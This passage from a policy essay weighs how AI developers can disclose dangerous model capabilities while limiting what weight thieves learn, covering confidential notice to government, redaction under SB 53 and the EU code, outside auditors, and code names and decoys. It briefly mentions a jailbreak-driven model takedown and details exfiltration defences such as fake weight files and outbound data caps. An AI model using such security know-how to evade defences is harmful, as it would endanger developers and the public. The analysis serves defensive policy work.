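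Private notice also gives officials influence over the company. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict when Mythos Preview appeared. The Defense Department had recently labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. A developer that expects officials to use bad news against it has a reason to delay the news or withhold some of it.

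Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, also thinks trust is low. She traces much of this to 12 June, when the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said the cause was a narrow jailbreak, and it restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman's remedy is an "AI Threat Fusion Center", with cleared staff and classified computers, where companies and intelligence agencies could exchange information. It would give developers classified intelligence about how hostile groups are trying to acquire and use dangerous abilities, which a public announcement could not do.

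The events of June also show a weakness of confidential notice, which is that officials who learn privately that a model is dangerous may then act publicly. Even a meeting can reveal information. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited Washington to preview a new model to cabinet members and legislators, and reporters questioned him in the corridors. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi guessed that the model was GPT-6. An intelligence service could have made the same guess before OpenAI's first statement about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August.

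The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of them has a 0.2% chance of letting the secret out before release, whether by talking or through a compromised computer. With ten people the chance of a leak is about 2%, and with 200 it is about 33%. Developers have this problem even without telling the government, as Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. (In July 2026 it stopped sharing the complete version with all staff who have ordinary clearance.)

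Government files could also become a target. Company announcements are hard to compare because each company describes its own model by its own definitions. The NSA would rank models from several companies on the same test. A state that stole the rankings could choose among American models far better than it could from press releases. Hackers have stolen sensitive files from American agencies before. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of background-check records on more than 21 million people.

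California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if the developer notifies the office in writing, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. Because they follow a regular schedule, the arrival of a summary reveals nothing. But an emergency office presumably has weaker defences than the NSA, so how much the developer puts in each summary matters a great deal.

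### Publication with the details removed

Developers already publish reports with passages removed. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, omitted text that would have directly increased the risk of misuse, or revealed commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Under its current policy, Anthropic may remove material from a Risk Report for reasons including legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason for it.

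SB 53 works similarly. A large developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, its capability thresholds and how it secures the weights of unreleased models. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the complete version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

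New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to the Californian law. In July 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would apply a version of the two states' approach nationwide. thezvi, who had not yet read the full bill, listed its main parts as public safety frameworks, model reports, reports on the risks of internal use, incident reports and redaction rules. An under secretary of commerce would enforce it, and states could no longer enforce their own rules. thezvi worried that nobody would enforce the rules if the under secretary lacked interest.

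The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives more of the information to officials and less to the public. Companies that sign it send their safety frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries can leave out anything that would make the protections less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information.

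SB 53 might allow a developer to withhold the threshold finding itself, since it does not limit redactions to details of defences. The developer could argue that publishing the results of a cyberattack test would endanger national security by attracting thieves. But it would normally have to disclose the redaction, and a note that cyberattack results were removed for reasons of national security is almost as informative as the results. A developer could avoid this only by always withholding such results, including for its weak models.

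The EU code's wording seems better suited to keeping details of defences secret than findings about a model's abilities, since publishing such a finding alone doesn't weaken access controls. A developer might reply that publishing it makes an attack more likely, and that secrecy about a model's value is itself a protection. The code doesn't clearly exclude that reading, but a developer relying on it would have to persuade the AI Office, which has the full report.

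The question matters less than it seems for unreleased models, because SB 53 requires a public report only when a model is deployed. While a model is only in internal use, the developer reports its risks to California in confidence. OpenAI's 7 August statement about Astra and Anthropic's unscheduled analyses of internal models therefore go beyond what SB 53's rules on model reports require. The deployment rule probably wasn't designed to limit what attackers learn, but it makes the public report due at about the time a state attacker can start testing the model, when the threshold finding adds least to what the attacker knows.

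Removing details preserves most of the public benefits, since governments and hospitals can act on a warning without reading about network controls. But it makes security claims harder to check for critics who want to do so, such as Habryka. In terms of the formula, redaction protects $s$ but does little about $q$ unless the developer also removes the finding, which would remove the warning too.

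Anthropic also keeps its legal duties separate from its voluntary policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* explains that the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and relies on it for legal requirements such as those in SB 53. Anthropic could therefore disclose much less in its voluntary reports without changing what it must publish by law.

### Auditors who publish a verdict

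An outside auditor could examine what the public can't see and publish a judgement of it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose this for the whole industry. Auditors would get access to staff, the inner workings of models, and records of training and decisions. They would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and best practice elsewhere. The audits would cover protection against model theft, among other subjects, and would include internal models as well as released ones. Company boards and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version.

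Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, auditors have more access to secret information and examine the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

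The simplest version of the idea predates the paper. A commenter discussing *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* suggested that Anthropic could share an unpublished policy with an auditor, who would then say publicly whether it was any good.

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since done something like this in examining what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR received a version with five passages that the public couldn't read, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on secret evidence, so readers would know when they were taking its word.

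Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company asks them to publish comments within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were reasonable, but they may not reveal confidential information.

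If reviews happened only when they were compulsory, outsiders who heard of one would know at once that a model had crossed the threshold for automated research. Reviewing every Risk Report would avoid this, and Anthropic said in February that it was already running trials even though its models did not yet require review. Regular reviews help for the same reason that regular reports do, but their detailed findings stay private.

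In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Because these evaluators are always there, their arrival can't be another clue that something important is happening. Brundage and colleagues want continuous assessment for a different reason. AI systems change so often that an auditor's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, so they think each conclusion should state its assumptions and lapse when those no longer hold.

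An auditor's verdict could deter attackers. They have less reason to discount it than a developer's own claims, because an auditor would lose its reputation by lying. The auditor could report that the developer meets a particular security level without naming a model or describing any controls. However, a negative verdict would invite attacks, so the auditor would have to give the developer time to fix the problem before publishing. Until then, the public would not know about the problem.

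An auditor might also have resolved the argument between Habryka and Karnofsky. It could have visited the data centres, counted the people with physical access and tested whether any of them could extract the weights. It could then have told readers whether Anthropic met its standard without revealing the layout of a cloud company's buildings.

All this depends on the auditor being independent and competent. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. An auditor that relies on Anthropic's fees might not be much stricter. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, imposing waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and finding other ways to pay for audits.

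Auditors are also new targets. One that worked for several developers would know the weaknesses of each, and might have a smaller security budget than any of them. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at the developer's offices, or having an AI system summarise it. These measures reduce what a thief could take from the auditor's own computers, but offer less protection against an auditor recruited by a foreign service.

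### Code names and decoys

A code name lets staff discuss a model without revealing what it can do. It also slows down an intruder, who may find dozens of models on a network and not know which is which. This protection ends once someone connects the name with a description. The name "Model 2" reveals almost nothing, but Anthropic published the model's test results beside it. An intruder still wouldn't know what the files were called internally, so the name may still have offered a little protection.

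Decoys go further by giving the thief something worthless to steal. The fake weights that Anthropic planned in 2024 would be especially useful combined with a cap on outbound data. Suppose a network holds one real file and three convincing fakes, each a terabyte in size. At 1 megabit per second, each file takes about three months to copy. An intruder who picks at random would have to copy 2.5 files on average to get the real one, which would take more than seven months and carry a high chance of setting off an alarm. But the decoys would be useless against an insider who knows which file is real.

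A developer could announce stronger safeguards for a mediocre model to draw attackers away from a better one. Unlike fake files inside a private network, a false announcement would mislead the public. If the developer did this often, its announcements would no longer help attackers, but hospitals and governments would also lose warnings they need.

Outsiders who discovered such a bluff would also have reason to doubt the developer's other safety claims, including reassuring ones. The bluff might be illegal too, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. There is no public evidence that any AI developer has tried this, but a successful bluff would not leave any.

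### Comparing the alternatives

A developer could combine several of these measures. For instance, it might protect all its models to one standard, have auditors check that standard every six months, and warn the public about a new kind of ability without naming the model. The table compares each measure separately with the main benefits of publication.

| Alternative | Disclosure cost | Holding the developer to its promises | Warning governments and defenders | Helping other developers |
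|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same protection for every model | Lower, if test results don't reveal the valuable model | Easier, with one standard to check | Weaker, without a safeguard level for each model | Unaffected |
| Reports on a fixed schedule | Slightly lower; contents can still reveal value | Mostly kept, but late | Up to about seven months late | Kept, but late |
| Confidential notice to government | Much lower, unless files leak | Mostly lost to the public | Depends on whom officials tell | Mostly lost |
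| Publication with details removed | Lower for defences, little changed for value | Kept for abilities, weaker for security | Kept | Partly kept |
| Auditors who publish a verdict | Low, if audits are regular and cover the whole company | Kept, if the auditor is independent | Weak, unless combined with a public warning | Partly kept, through shared standards |
| Code names and decoys | Slightly lower inside the network; lower still with public bluffs | Unaffected by internal decoys, ruined by bluffs | Unaffected by internal decoys, ruined by bluffs | Unaffected by internal decoys, ruined by bluffs |
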